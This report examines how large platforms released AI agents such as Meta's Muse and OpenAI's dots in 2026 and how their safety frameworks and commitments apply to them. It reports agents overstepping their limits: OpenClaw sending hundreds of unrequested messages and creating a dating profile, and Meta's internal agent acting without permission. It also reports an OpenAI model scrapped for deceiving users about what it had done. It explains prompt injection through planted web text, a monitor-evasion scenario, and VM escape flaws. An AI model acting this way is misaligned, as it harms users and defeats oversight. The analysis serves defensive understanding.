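# Safety commitments and the rollout of AI agents at large technology platforms

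## What AI agents do and what their makers have promised

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that takes actions, such as sending email or buying goods, with little step-by-step instruction. A chatbot, by contrast, answers questions and drafts text for the user to act on. In September 2026, Meta began offering an agent called Muse and OpenAI began offering one called dots, both of which people can connect to their own accounts. Google and Microsoft have been building agents too. All four are platform companies, meaning that each can offer a new product directly to a very large existing user base. Since 2023, all four have made safety commitments, which are public statements of what they will or won't do to keep their AI safe. The main joint commitments predate these agents and were written mainly to address weapons, cyberattacks and social bias.

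### How an agent carries out a task

A chatbot can help word a reply to an email, for example. Ortutay (2026) explains in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* that an agent can in theory receive a coworker's message, work out a likely answer and send it.

An AI agent uses the same sort of language model as a chatbot, and the model only produces text. Developers connect it to software that gives it a list of tools, such as a web browser, a calendar or a payment form, and carries out the model's written requests to use them. Stored credentials, such as passwords, let the tools work inside the user's accounts. The software also stores notes on the user's preferences and unfinished business between sessions, which is called memory. To carry out a task, the software sends the model the goal and a record of what has happened so far, the model writes the next step,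 and the software executes it and adds the result to the record. This loop repeats until the task is complete or a limit stops it. A timer or an incoming message can start the loop, so the user need not be present.

The new products follow this pattern. Meta says Muse runs on a dedicated virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) that holds both the agent and the user's data. OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese edition of the launch announcement, describes a dot as always on, with its own cloud computer and connections to more than 4,000 apps. *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026) notes that both agents can reach a user's emails, logins and calendar.

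Both can also arrange travel, according to Ortutay and to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. For example, a user might ask an agent to book a trip to a cousin's wedding on a budget of $900, with the wedding details somewhere in the user's inbox. The agent would search the mail for the invitation, read the date and place, and check the calendar for clashes. It would then open airline and hotel sites, compare prices, fill in the passenger's details, pay with a stored card and email the cousin an arrival time.

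Suppose the invitation mentions a family dinner on Thursday and the ceremony on Saturday, and the agent books a nonrefundable flight for Saturday morning. Each step worked, but the trip is wrong because the agent pursued a slightly different goal from the user's. Or suppose the calendar shows a meeting on Friday, and the agent cancels it and writes to everyone invited, although the user only asked for a trip. Similar cases have already happened with OpenClaw, a free agent program that became popular early in 2026. One user reported that it "went rogue" and sent hundreds of messages after gaining access to iMessage, according to *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026). A student who had let his OpenClaw agent explore various sites later discovered that it had set up a dating profile for him and was screening matches.

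An agent can leak data without any attacker. If it finds a passport number in an old email to complete an airline booking, then pastes the same details into a hotel's form, it has disclosed the number to a company that doesn't need it. An attacker can do more damage through prompt injection, which is text planted in a web page, email or file that an agent reads and wrongly treats as an instruction. This works because a language model receives the user's request and the contents of a stranger's web page as the same kind of text, and has no fully reliable way to tell which it should obey. A line in a hotel listing could therefore cause the agent to redirect a payment or send private mail elsewhere.

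Mijares Torres reports that security experts considered OpenClaw risky because it has access to private data, can communicate with the outside world and takes in untrusted content, a combination one researcher called the "lethal trifecta". The wedding trip requires all three. Taking away the inbox, the booking forms or the open web would make the agent safer but unable to do the job. A common remedy is an approval step, where the agent must get the user's consent before acting. If that step comes just before payment, a user who reads carefully will catch the Saturday flight, but the passport number may have gone out several steps earlier. And a user who has to approve thirty small actions is likely to stop reading them.

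### What the companies promised, and to whom

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first joint promises on 21 July 2023, when they announced voluntary commitments to the Biden administration at the White House. They agreed to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to report publicly on what the systems could and could not do, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments and a general principle that companies have a duty to make sure products are safe "before introducing them to the public".

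The drafters came close to anticipating agents when they listed "the effects of system interaction and tool use" among the subjects for testing, alongside biological and cyber risks. But where a commitment mentions particular models, it covers only those more powerful overall than any on the market at the time, including GPT-4. A company that adds tools, passwords and memory to a model already on sale creates a product with new dangers but arguably doesn't release a new model, so those commitments may not cover it.

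Eight more companies signed in September 2023 and Apple followed in July 2024, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Wang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories on documents the companies had published by the end of 2024, and the average score was 53%. A low score may mean that a company broke its word, or that it kept its word but published nothing. Outsiders cannot tell which because, as the paper points out, nobody set up a way to monitor the commitments or inform the public about them. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* notes that the companies' wording also did not settle whether senior managers must hear the test results before deciding on a release, or whether outside experts would get the final version of a model or an earlier one that might still change.

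At the AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, four leading developers also agreed to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced a more demanding set of promises, the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen organisations signed, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI of France, Samsung Electronics of South Korea and Zhipu of China. Each promised to define thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable and, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep the risk below them. Each also promised to publish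 a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The signatories agreed to consider both a model's abilities and the context in which they deploy a system, which ought to include the accounts and tools an agent can reach. The commitments apply only to frontier AI, though, and a signatory may withhold information that would increase risk or disproportionately expose commercial secrets.

A frontier safety framework of the kind promised in Seoul is a company's published rules for testing its most capable models for severe risks and deciding what safeguards a release needs. Each company writes its own, addresses it to the public and can revise it. The first appeared in September 2023, before the Seoul summit. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compared twelve frameworks, including those of all four platform companies, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).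 Most rely on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards.

Statements made at a product launch are the least formal promises. A company addresses them to customers and reporters, in a blog post or from a stage, and chooses what to include. Meta stressed safety and privacy when it launched Muse. OpenAI's announcement of dots has headings on built-in protections, permissions and the approval of actions, and assures users that they stay in control. These promises matter most for the wedding trip, because the thresholds in a company's safety framework concern dangers such as biological weapons. A company could respect every threshold while its agent booked tickets for the wrong date or exposed passport numbers every day.

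### Ways of testing and releasing a product

In red teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system fail or do harm. Meta (2023) told the organisers of the Bletchley summit that employees, contract workers and outside firms had probed Llama 2, an earlier language model, for help with crimes, unqualified medical advice and other harmful output. They used tricks such as misspelt requests and false premises. Meta also submitted the model to the DEF CON hacker convention, where more than 2,500 people attacked systems from several companies. These exercises tested what a model would write, but red teaming an agent must also cover what it does with its tools and with text it finds along the way.

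In dogfooding, a company's own staff use an unreleased product to find faults. Staff who run their own errands through an agent will find problems that an attacker would never look for, such as misread dates and unwanted emails. But they know more about software than most customers and can ask a colleague when something looks odd, so a smooth trial among employees is weak evidence of how customers will fare.

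A system card is a document published with a model or product to report its tests, known risks and safeguards, but companies have used the name for different kinds of documents. Meta had 24 system cards by October 2023. Those for its generative AI products explained to consumers how a system worked and used their data, and included an interactive demonstration and usage tips. Such a card could be informative without reporting how often the system had failed in testing.

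In a staged release, a company gives a product to small groups first, and wider access is meant to depend on what it learns. Muse began with adults in the United States, and dots began with paying subscribers. Those limits alone do not make a release staged, because a company may restrict a launch for reasons of cost, law or marketing. A restriction counts as a safety measure to the extent that the company has decided what it is looking for and what result would stop the expansion.

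### The race in 2026

In November 2025, Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, started the project that became OpenClaw. The software runs on the user's machine, calls an outside language model and takes instructions through messaging apps. People used it to clear inboxes, reserve restaurant tables and check in for flights. In less than three months, users of the code-sharing site GitHub gave it 196,000 stars, a mark of approval. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) found that level of excitement remarkable for an open-source project of that age. One of the project's maintainers warned that anyone who could not use a command line should not use the software.

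OpenAI hired Steinberger in mid-February. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that Steinberger would "drive the next generation of personal agents". OpenClaw went to a foundation. Steinberger wrote on his website, steipete, that he next wanted to build an agent "that even my mum can use", and that this would take much more thought about safety. Meta had also tried to hire him, according to The Decoder's *Google and Meta race to build personal AI agents*. In March the Chinese government restricted the use of OpenClaw in state agencies and banks on security grounds. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, likened OpenClaw to a virus in February, but by May Microsoft was internally testing a product based on it.

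Google and Meta were also developing agents by then, according to a May article in The Decoder that drew on reports in Business Insider and The Information. Google employees were testing an agent code-named Remy in a staff version of the Gemini app. Google had shut down its earlier browser agent, Project Mariner, on 4 May. Meta planned to start testing an agent called Hatch internally by the end of June, after training it on imitations of sites such as DoorDash and Reddit. Meta had also raised its spending on AI infrastructure for the year to as much as $145 billion, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wanted products that would earn some of that back.

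In August Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay promising everyone a personal agent that would work around the clock. Meta launched Muse on 8 September. SpaceX released a rival called Grok Bot, and The Information reported in *OpenAI Develops Features to Counter Grok Bot, Mulls Response to Meta’s Muse* that OpenAI was considering how to respond to both. OpenAI responded on 29 September by launching dots at its developer conference. On the same day Meta connected Muse to a range of tools for small businesses. In mid-October Siegler (2026) wrote in *The AI Assistant Wars* that a field of promising start-ups had turned into "a full-on war" in six weeks.

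### The case for releasing early and the case for waiting

A platform gains from being early because an agent is harder to replace than a chatbot. A user has reason to stay after connecting a mailbox, a calendar and a bank card to an agent that has gathered months of notes on their preferences. ChatGPT leads in chatbots, but Fried (2026), in *Meet OpenAI's "dots"*, wrote that OpenAI would have to earn that status again. Meta's Muse, which could draw on the company's billions of existing users, topped the download charts soon after its release. Meta also stands to earn income directly from Muse, which it plans to fund by taking a cut of transactions, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a summary of reporting by the newsletter Platformer.

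The same reach multiplies mistakes. If ten million people gave an agent one task a day, and one task in 100,000 went badly wrong, a hundred people would be affected every day. A prompt injection that worked on one account might work on many others, since they all run the same software. A start-up whose agent failed this way might lose its only product. Meta would also have to worry about WhatsApp and Instagram, and OpenAI about ChatGPT, because people who stop trusting a company with their email may stop trusting it with other things.

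Companies that release early say they need to learn from real use. Meta told the Bletchley organisers that feedback after release remained important even with extensive testing beforehand, and that staff would review users' reports and use the results in further training. The White House signatories accepted that weaknesses may remain after thorough red teaming, which is why they promised rewards to outsiders who find them. The argument is strong for agents, because an imitation shopping site contains only the oddities its builders thought of, and no test inbox is as disorderly as a real one. Delay by the large companies also does not keep people away from agents, since hundreds of thousands had shown an interest in OpenClaw. A product with a security team behind it may well be safer than what they would otherwise install.

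The first argument for waiting is that a user can report a bad answer and ignore it, but by the time anyone reports a bad action, the agent has already spent the money or sent the messages. Some of the people affected, such as those who received the hundreds of iMessages, never agreed to take part in a trial. Private testing can also find serious faults. The day before it launched dots, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped a newer model, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. Critics of voluntary measures add that the public can hardly tell whether a company did such testing well, and Wang and colleagues warn that a pledge can make a company seem to have acted when it has changed nothing.

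Much of the disagreement is about which failures a company can learn from. Users notice a flight booked for the wrong day and complain, so an early release to a small group should reveal such errors quickly and with tolerable harm. But users may see no sign that an agent has copied a passport number into the wrong form or forwarded an email on a stranger's instructions. A company that relies on complaints will hear little about these failures, however long the trial lasts. The argument for learning from use is therefore much weaker for such failures, unless the company also inspects what its agents have done.

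## What the written safety frameworks cover and when they allow a release

OpenAI, Meta, Google, Microsoft and Amazon each have a frontier safety framework, which sets out the company's most detailed conditions for releasing a model. All five frameworks concentrate on disasters such as a biological attack rather than on an agent's everyday mistakes.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is in its second version, dated 15 April 2025. In April 2026, Meta replaced an older document with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Google DeepMind, Google's AI research division, published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) nine days later. METR described the frameworks of Microsoft and Amazon as they stood in December 2025.

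| Company | Version | Severe risks covered | What triggers stronger safeguards | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | "High" or "Critical" capability | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Meta | 2 (April 2026) | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks and mass fraud; loss of control over AI | The model could substantially contribute to a catastrophe | Safeguards bring the risk down to "moderate or lower" |
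| Google DeepMind | 3.1 (April 2026) | Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; large-scale manipulation; automated AI research and misaligned models | A "tracked" or "critical" capability level | An internal body finds the remaining risk acceptable |
| Microsoft, from METR | As of December 2025 | The same four kinds of weapon; cyberattacks; advanced autonomy | A rating on a scale from low to critical | Has conditions for halting release and development |
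| Amazon, from METR | As of December 2025 | The same four kinds of weapon; cyberattacks; automated AI research | A "critical capability threshold" | Has conditions for halting release |

### How OpenAI's framework leads to a decision

Under its framework, OpenAI first determines whether a danger is one it tracks. A danger qualifies if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible with older tools) and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A footnote defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. It lists five other subjects for further research, including a model's ability to act alone for long periods and its tendency to deliberately underperform in tests.

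Staff then run automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, because a determined attacker would look for ways around refusals. They also give the model the best supporting software available. For biological weapons, the tests cover the model's knowledge of each stage of the work and its ability to use relevant tools, such as those for ordering materials online. Each test has a preset score that indicates the model may have crossed a threshold. If the results need checking, the company can arrange what it calls "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or assessments by outside experts.

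The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee. It would rate the laboratory model High if the model gave a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, compared with the tools available in 2021, and Critical if the model enabled an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development as well. The committee decides the rating using "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", not test scores alone.

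For a model at High, staff list the ways a disaster could happen, choose safeguards against each and measure how well the safeguards work. They might train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor what users ask for, or restrict access to trusted customers. The committee then judges whether these measures "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what that phrase means in practice when it published this version in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). A critic replied in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the sections on safeguards specify no level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". The criticism is fair, because two careful committees could read the same test results and reach opposite decisions without breaking a rule.

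The committee can only make recommendations. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the committee's participation. The executive who accepts the risks of a launch may therefore also be the one with the most to gain from it. The company's leadership appoints the committee's members for one-year terms. A committee of the board can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

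For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results in each tracked area and its reasons for going ahead. It may redact or summarise this information to protect safety or intellectual property. Outside testing depends on whether OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and whether suitable testers are available. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, says OpenAI has not published risk assessments it had committed to publish (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

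### How the other companies decide

Meta begins with a list of catastrophes and works backwards to scenarios that could cause them. One scenario is a small group of people with little skill acquiring a chemical weapon, and another is an AI system disabling the software that monitors it. Staff estimate how much a model could contribute to each scenario before they add any safeguards. They choose evaluations to suit the model and have no fixed set of tests. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the model's rating, and a release needs the Chief AI Officer's approval.

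Meta promises to publish more than OpenAI does. It says it will release a "preparedness report" for each frontier release, with test results, safeguards and the reasons for the decision. The report should also disclose known weaknesses in the tests and undesirable behaviors the model learned in training, such as scheming. Meta says it will explain any redactions as far as it safely can.

Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds slightly below its critical capability levels to give staff time to prepare. A model that reaches a critical level needs a safety case, a reasoned argument, open to assessment, that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. An "appropriate governance function" must accept the argument before an external release, but the framework does not identify the people who perform that function. They may also let a small group of trusted testers use a model that has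 not gone through the full capability assessment.

In the disclosure section of its framework, Google commits to "aim" to inform governments if a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, but it does not promise to publish test results. A review of the update, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considered it an improvement overall but found the governance section thin and outside accountability limited.

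Microsoft defines its thresholds with descriptions rather than scores because it wants flexibility while the science of testing is young. On weapons, for example, a model is at the medium level if it gives an expert some help with a known threat. It is at the high level if it gives an expert significant help with a new threat, or if it helps someone with an ordinary science education with a known threat. At Amazon, the development team applies safeguards once tests show that a model has crossed a threshold. METR compared twelve frameworks and found conditions for halting a model's development in eight, including Microsoft's but not Amazon's.

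### Whether the frameworks cover everyday harm

An agent might send $900 to the wrong hotel, delete a year of email or put private photos in a public album. These errors are all plausible, and a company could measure how often they happen. Exposing the photos also resembles the irreversible harm in OpenAI's criteria, because nobody can reliably undo it. But none of these errors comes close to OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which requires hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It would take more than 110 million lost payments of $900 to reach even $100 billion.

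Meta's criteria lead to the same result. Meta leaves even some catastrophic harms to other internal processes if the harms unfold gradually or can be partly repaired. Google DeepMind added a lower tier of "significant" risks in April, but these concern either smaller attacks with the same kinds of weapon or models that could undermine human control. Google (2026) describes separate content and use policies for matters such as child safety and medical information.

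Meta's rules on mass fraud come closest to the problems a consumer might face. They cover "significant financial loss to individuals or organizations" and describe criminals who use AI to find victims, win their trust and move the money. A successful prompt injection against a popular agent could cause losses on a similar scale. If it took $900 from each of ten million users, the total loss would be $9 billion. Meta gives no figure for "significant", so its staff might count such an attack as a catastrophe, although the loss would be far below OpenAI's minimum.

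The tests are also poorly suited to this purpose because a capability threshold concerns how much a model can do, whereas wrong payments usually come from something it does badly, such as misreading a date or obeying a line in a hotel listing. A weak model that makes many such mistakes will pass a test for dangerous biological knowledge more easily than a strong, careful model. Under Meta's rules, a model rated moderate or lower is safe for broad release as far as the listed catastrophes are concerned, but the rating doesn't measure how often the model would misspend a user's money.

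The frameworks cover agents in some cases. Meta promises a new report when it adds tools or agent software to a released model, if the change materially increases the model's abilities in the areas the framework covers. Connecting the model to a mailbox and a bank card probably would not do so. OpenAI's framework applies to new features that have "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold", which most features of a personal assistant would not have.

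Some of the safeguards against disaster would also help ordinary users. OpenAI suggests containing a model that acts against its instructions through human approval of an agent's actions, limits on its passwords and other credentials, and a log that nobody can edit. Human approval could stop a wrong payment, and the log would help explain how one happened. But OpenAI lists these measures as examples for models at High capability, so its framework does not require them for an agent running on a less capable model.

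Meta has made one promise more relevant to daily use, to publish a model spec describing how its models should behave, including when they act as agents. The spec will cover honesty, following instructions and reasonable care, and Meta will also publish tests of how well its models follow it. Customers could find the results useful, but the framework sets no minimum score for releasing a model.

There are good reasons to keep rules about catastrophes separate. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. A committee that also had to review minor errors, such as misread dates, would have less time for biological weapons. Some tolerance for error is also reasonable because a company can refund a wrong payment. Still, a framework can cover more than catastrophes. METR notes that the AI company Cohere includes insecure code and illegal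 discrimination in its framework, and that the chipmaker NVIDIA considers a model's intended use and level of autonomy when deciding which risks apply.

Because the frameworks have a narrower scope, the companies decide about everyday harm through other internal reviews. Meta requires a risk review for every launch, and OpenAI has other safety measures for less severe harms. Neither framework limits how many wrong payments or deleted inboxes the company would accept. If an agent starts losing people's money, outsiders can criticise the result but can't point to a broken promise in the framework. Employees who want to delay a launch over deleted inboxes also have to argue their case without a written rule, whereas they could cite a threshold if they were worried about biological weapons.

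### How a company can relax or rewrite its rules

OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust the safeguards it requires of itself in an area if another developer releases a High or Critical system in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its protections stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are stronger.

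OpenAI argues that a careless rival raises the risk for everyone and limits what OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. If a would-be attacker can get full help elsewhere, strict refusals by OpenAI may do little except frustrate legitimate researchers. A newsletter article, *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*, presented the clause as a sign of growing competitive pressure. The conditions make the clause hard to invoke quietly, but they protect less well against a gradual decline. OpenAI could lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer, and a third company could then use OpenAI's new level to justify lowering its own.

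A rival's conduct can affect a release even if OpenAI never invokes the clause. The Safety Advisory Group also considers the existing risk from other companies' models when deciding whether safeguards are sufficient, and that part of the framework does not separately require OpenAI to announce the effect. Google DeepMind's staff may similarly conclude that a model adds little risk if others of similar ability are already available with few safeguards. Google has not promised to tell the public when this reasoning affects a decision.

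Companies can also change what a framework covers. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025, saying that it did not fit the definition of severe harm and that the company would deal with political manipulation through other policies. The critique *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* accepts that society as a whole must handle much of the problem but says this does not excuse OpenAI. Google still covers harmful manipulation, in a form it calls exploratory. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union.

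Meta's April 2026 revision made some rules stricter and at least one vaguer. It added loss of control to the risks covered. It also lowered the threshold for requiring safeguards. The earlier framework defined its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe scenario, while the new one requires safeguards for a model that could substantially contribute to one. But the earlier version also said "we will stop development" if Meta could not mitigate a critical risk, and the revision removed those words while keeping the rest of the sentence. Meta now says it will continue development only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", and its own executives decide what is acceptable.

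OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. In August 2026, it announced a revision in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), after early evidence that its Astra model might already be at that level for cyberattacks. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it judged the model's safeguards sufficient for release.

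Anthropic made a larger change to its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. METR had listed the previous version among the policies that set conditions for halting development. The new version dropped the commitment to stop training unilaterally whenever safeguards were not ready, and separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it recommended for the industry. The company argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the world could become less safe. Critics saw this as abandoning the policy's central promise when competition had made it hard to keep.

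Google DeepMind also doubts how much one company can achieve alone. Its framework describes some safeguards as effective for society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". It recommends exceptional security against theft for a model that could fully automate the work of the company's AI researchers, but emphasises that the whole field must adopt such security.

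The argument is strong for weapons, because an attacker needs only one careless supplier. But a promise kept by one company still has some value, because it leaves attackers with fewer suppliers and can show that a safeguard is practical enough for lawmakers to require of everyone.

The argument is much weaker for consumer agents. Someone who connects a mailbox and a bank card to one company's agent depends on that company's safeguards. If Google's agent asks for approval before every payment, its users benefit whether or not Meta's agent does the same. Google might lose customers who prefer a faster assistant, but the safeguard would still protect those who stayed.

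## How Meta says it built and tested Muse

Meta published a technical account of Muse's safeguards on 8 September 2026, the day it launched the agent. Meta's safety framework sets no limit on wrong payments or leaked emails, so customers rely mainly on this account and the launch announcement to learn how the company tries to prevent them.

Tarek Sheasha, a vice president at Meta's AI unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, concedes in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (2026) that any agent of this kind will make mistakes and that attackers will sometimes reach it through the data it reads. He says Meta designed the system assuming the agent may be under attack, and built software around the language model to limit the damage.

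### How the design limits a misled agent

Meta had reason not to rely on the model alone. Muse runs on Muse Spark, a model Meta trained to carry out long tasks, use tools and be aware of prompt injection. The first version was still susceptible to prompt injection when it worked as an agent, as were many competing models, according to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*. Meta has since improved the model. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) reported that Meta released version 1.3 six days before Muse.

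Meta has also published a rule for developers, the Agents Rule of Two. An agent working unsupervised should have no more than two of the following in one session: exposure to untrusted content, access to private data, and the power to change things or communicate with the outside world. These are roughly the "lethal trifecta" that worried security experts about OpenClaw. If a task needs all three, a person should supervise the agent, or another reliable check should replace that supervision. Muse needs all three to book a trip, so under Meta's rule its safety depends on the checks around it.

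The outermost barrier is the virtual machine. Each user gets a separate one in Meta's cloud, with its own browser, storage and processing power, and it holds the user's data and the passwords for connected services. Muse sends limited data out of the machine so that the language model can process it and Meta can collect technical measurements. If the barrier holds, an attacker who takes over one person's agent cannot reach anyone else's.

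Meta also divides each virtual machine in two. The agent, all the tools it runs and the user's workspace are in a closed compartment called the runtime cell. The security software and more sensitive data are outside the cell. On a Linux computer, the root account can normally change anything, but root inside the cell has no special powers outside it. The agent can therefore install programs and rearrange its files without gaining control of the whole machine. It also lacks the Linux permissions to inspect other programs at will or reconfigure the network. Reconfiguring the network might let it bypass the checks on its traffic.

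Meta runs a set of models and classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) outside the cell. They inspect what the agent sends to the language model and what comes back, looking for attempted prompt injection and the severe risks covered by Meta's framework. An attacker who takes over the cell shouldn't be able to switch them off, but might still write an instruction they fail to recognise.

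Passwords and card numbers, including passwords that a user types into the agent's browser, go into secure storage that the agent can use but not read. Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, reports that Muse handles surrogate tokens, which stand in for the real credentials. An attacker who tricked the agent into repeating everything it could read should therefore get no usable password from this storage. But the storage doesn't protect secrets that people keep in ordinary messages. If a relative emailed the user a door code, an agent with permission to read the mailbox could presumably read the code.

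The last check is the Sentinel, a second agent that runs on the same machine as Muse but separately from it. Sheasha says all of Muse's dealings with the outside world go through the Sentinel and Muse cannot override it. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), the Sentinel allows each action Muse proposes, blocks it or asks the user. SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026) explains that the Sentinel first looks for an existing policy that authorises the action and asks the user if it finds none. A user can let Muse read email but not send it, or limit a permission to one transaction or a period of time.

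David Singleton, Meta's vice president of engineering for consumer products, has said that these approval requests go directly to the user without passing through the model. If the model wrote the requests, an attacker who had hijacked it could describe a payment to a stranger as a hotel deposit.

Meta's executives told Axios that they did not want Muse to ask about every small action, because people who get too many requests start approving them by reflex. Muse asks about sensitive actions and goes ahead with less risky ones that the user has already authorised. The compromise is sensible, but it makes a user's protection depend on which actions Meta treats as sensitive. Meta includes sending an email and making a purchase, though it is less obvious whether typing a phone number into a shop's form counts.

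### A purchase from start to finish

Suppose the user from the wedding example asks Muse to buy the couple a set of glasses for less than $80 and have them sent to the cousin's house. The request goes from the phone app to the user's virtual machine. Software in the runtime cell passes it to the language model, and the classifiers inspect both the request and the reply. The model generates a request to search the user's mail for the cousin's address. The user has already allowed Muse to read mail, so the Sentinel lets the search go ahead, and the secure storage supplies the login.

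Muse then opens a shop's website. A page there might contain a hidden instruction for agents to order six sets, or to paste the user's recent emails into a feedback form. The model may detect the instruction, and the classifiers may flag it. If both miss it, only the Sentinel can stop the emails from being sent. That could be difficult, because Muse has a good reason to send this shop some private information, including the cousin's name and address. The Sentinel would have to check what the text contains as well as where it is going.

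At checkout, Muse asks the user to approve the purchase. It can then pay through Link, a service from the payments company Stripe that generates a single-use card number. The shop never receives the real card number, so a thief who later stole its records could not use them to charge the card. The purchase also appears in an audit trail, which shows the user what Muse has done and plans to do.

The approval step would stop an order for six sets if the user looked at the total. If the user missed it, or if the glasses arrived broken, Link's protections might help. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) lists free returns on eligible purchases and cover for damaged or lost items. The emails in the feedback form have no comparable protection. The design therefore protects better against losses of money, where several safeguards overlap and some of the harm can be reversed, than against private information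 going to a website that Muse has a reason to contact.

### The testing before launch

Sheasha writes that staff had worked on Muse and used it themselves since early 2026. They gave it access to their inboxes, calendars and a shell (a program for running commands on a computer) and let it work unattended, "which didn't always work out as planned". Meta also used red teams, some of them made up of AI agents, and a private bug bounty, which paid security researchers for reporting flaws. In June it hired the founders of Virtue AI, which made tools for automated red teaming and for restricting AI systems while they run, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026).

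News reports disagreed about whether Meta planned to start or finish internal testing by the end of June. Sheasha's dates fit better with MediaPost's *Meta Reportedly Developing Agentic Assistant For Social Media Users*, which gave the end of June as the planned finish. Muse came out ten weeks after that date, which could mean the tests turned up more work than Meta expected.

Shortly before the launch, The Information's *Inside Meta's Efforts to Ensure Its Upcoming 'Hatch' AI Agent Won't Go Rogue* described an extensive effort to make the agent safe. (Hatch was Meta's internal name for Muse.) Drecksler's (2026) summary of the article, *Meta's internal testing of its unreleased Hatch AI agent*, reports that employees had recorded the agent acting without permission before the current safety layer was in place. A person familiar with the work said that a "hard gate" now paused the agent for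 the user's approval before it sent mail, opened a browser or connected to a network. The gate is probably the Sentinel or an early form of it, although the released Muse does not ask the user about every connection.

If that account is right, employee testing worked as intended, because staff found that the agent acted without permission and Meta added a gate that does not depend on the agent behaving well. But the months of staff use before Meta added the gate reveal little about how reliably it works. To judge that, an outsider would need to know when Meta added it and how many tasks employees ran afterwards. The model also changed during this period. Staff may have had version 1.3 well before its public release, but not since early 2026 if Meta had not built it by then.

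Meta has also tested the models behind Muse. Its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* covers the catastrophic risks in the company's framework. According to the University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model*, Meta tested the first Muse Spark before release with PropensityBench, a set of tests that imitates complex, high-stakes situations. Neither set of results helps much in predicting whether Muse will complete routine tasks correctly, such as sending the glasses to the right house.

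### Urgent repairs to the virtual machines

The barrier around the virtual machines needed urgent work in the last two weeks before launch. Muse uses KVM, the part of Linux that lets one physical computer run many virtual ones. Drawing on internal documents and a source at Meta, Koebler (2026) reported in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* that engineers found several ways for an agent to break out of its virtual machine. At least one could have let an ordinary user reach data in Meta's sensitive internal databases. Several of the flaws were in the underlying Linux software, and at least one was related to an exploit found in July.

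Meta began a concentrated repair effort on 27 August, and the matter reached Mark Zuckerberg. Engineers reduced the number of systems the agents could reach and restricted the network addresses the host computers could contact. On 18 September, three Meta executives wrote in an internal post that the effort had lasted a "handful of weeks and weekends". Muse launched twelve days after the effort began, so some of the work probably continued after customers had started using it.

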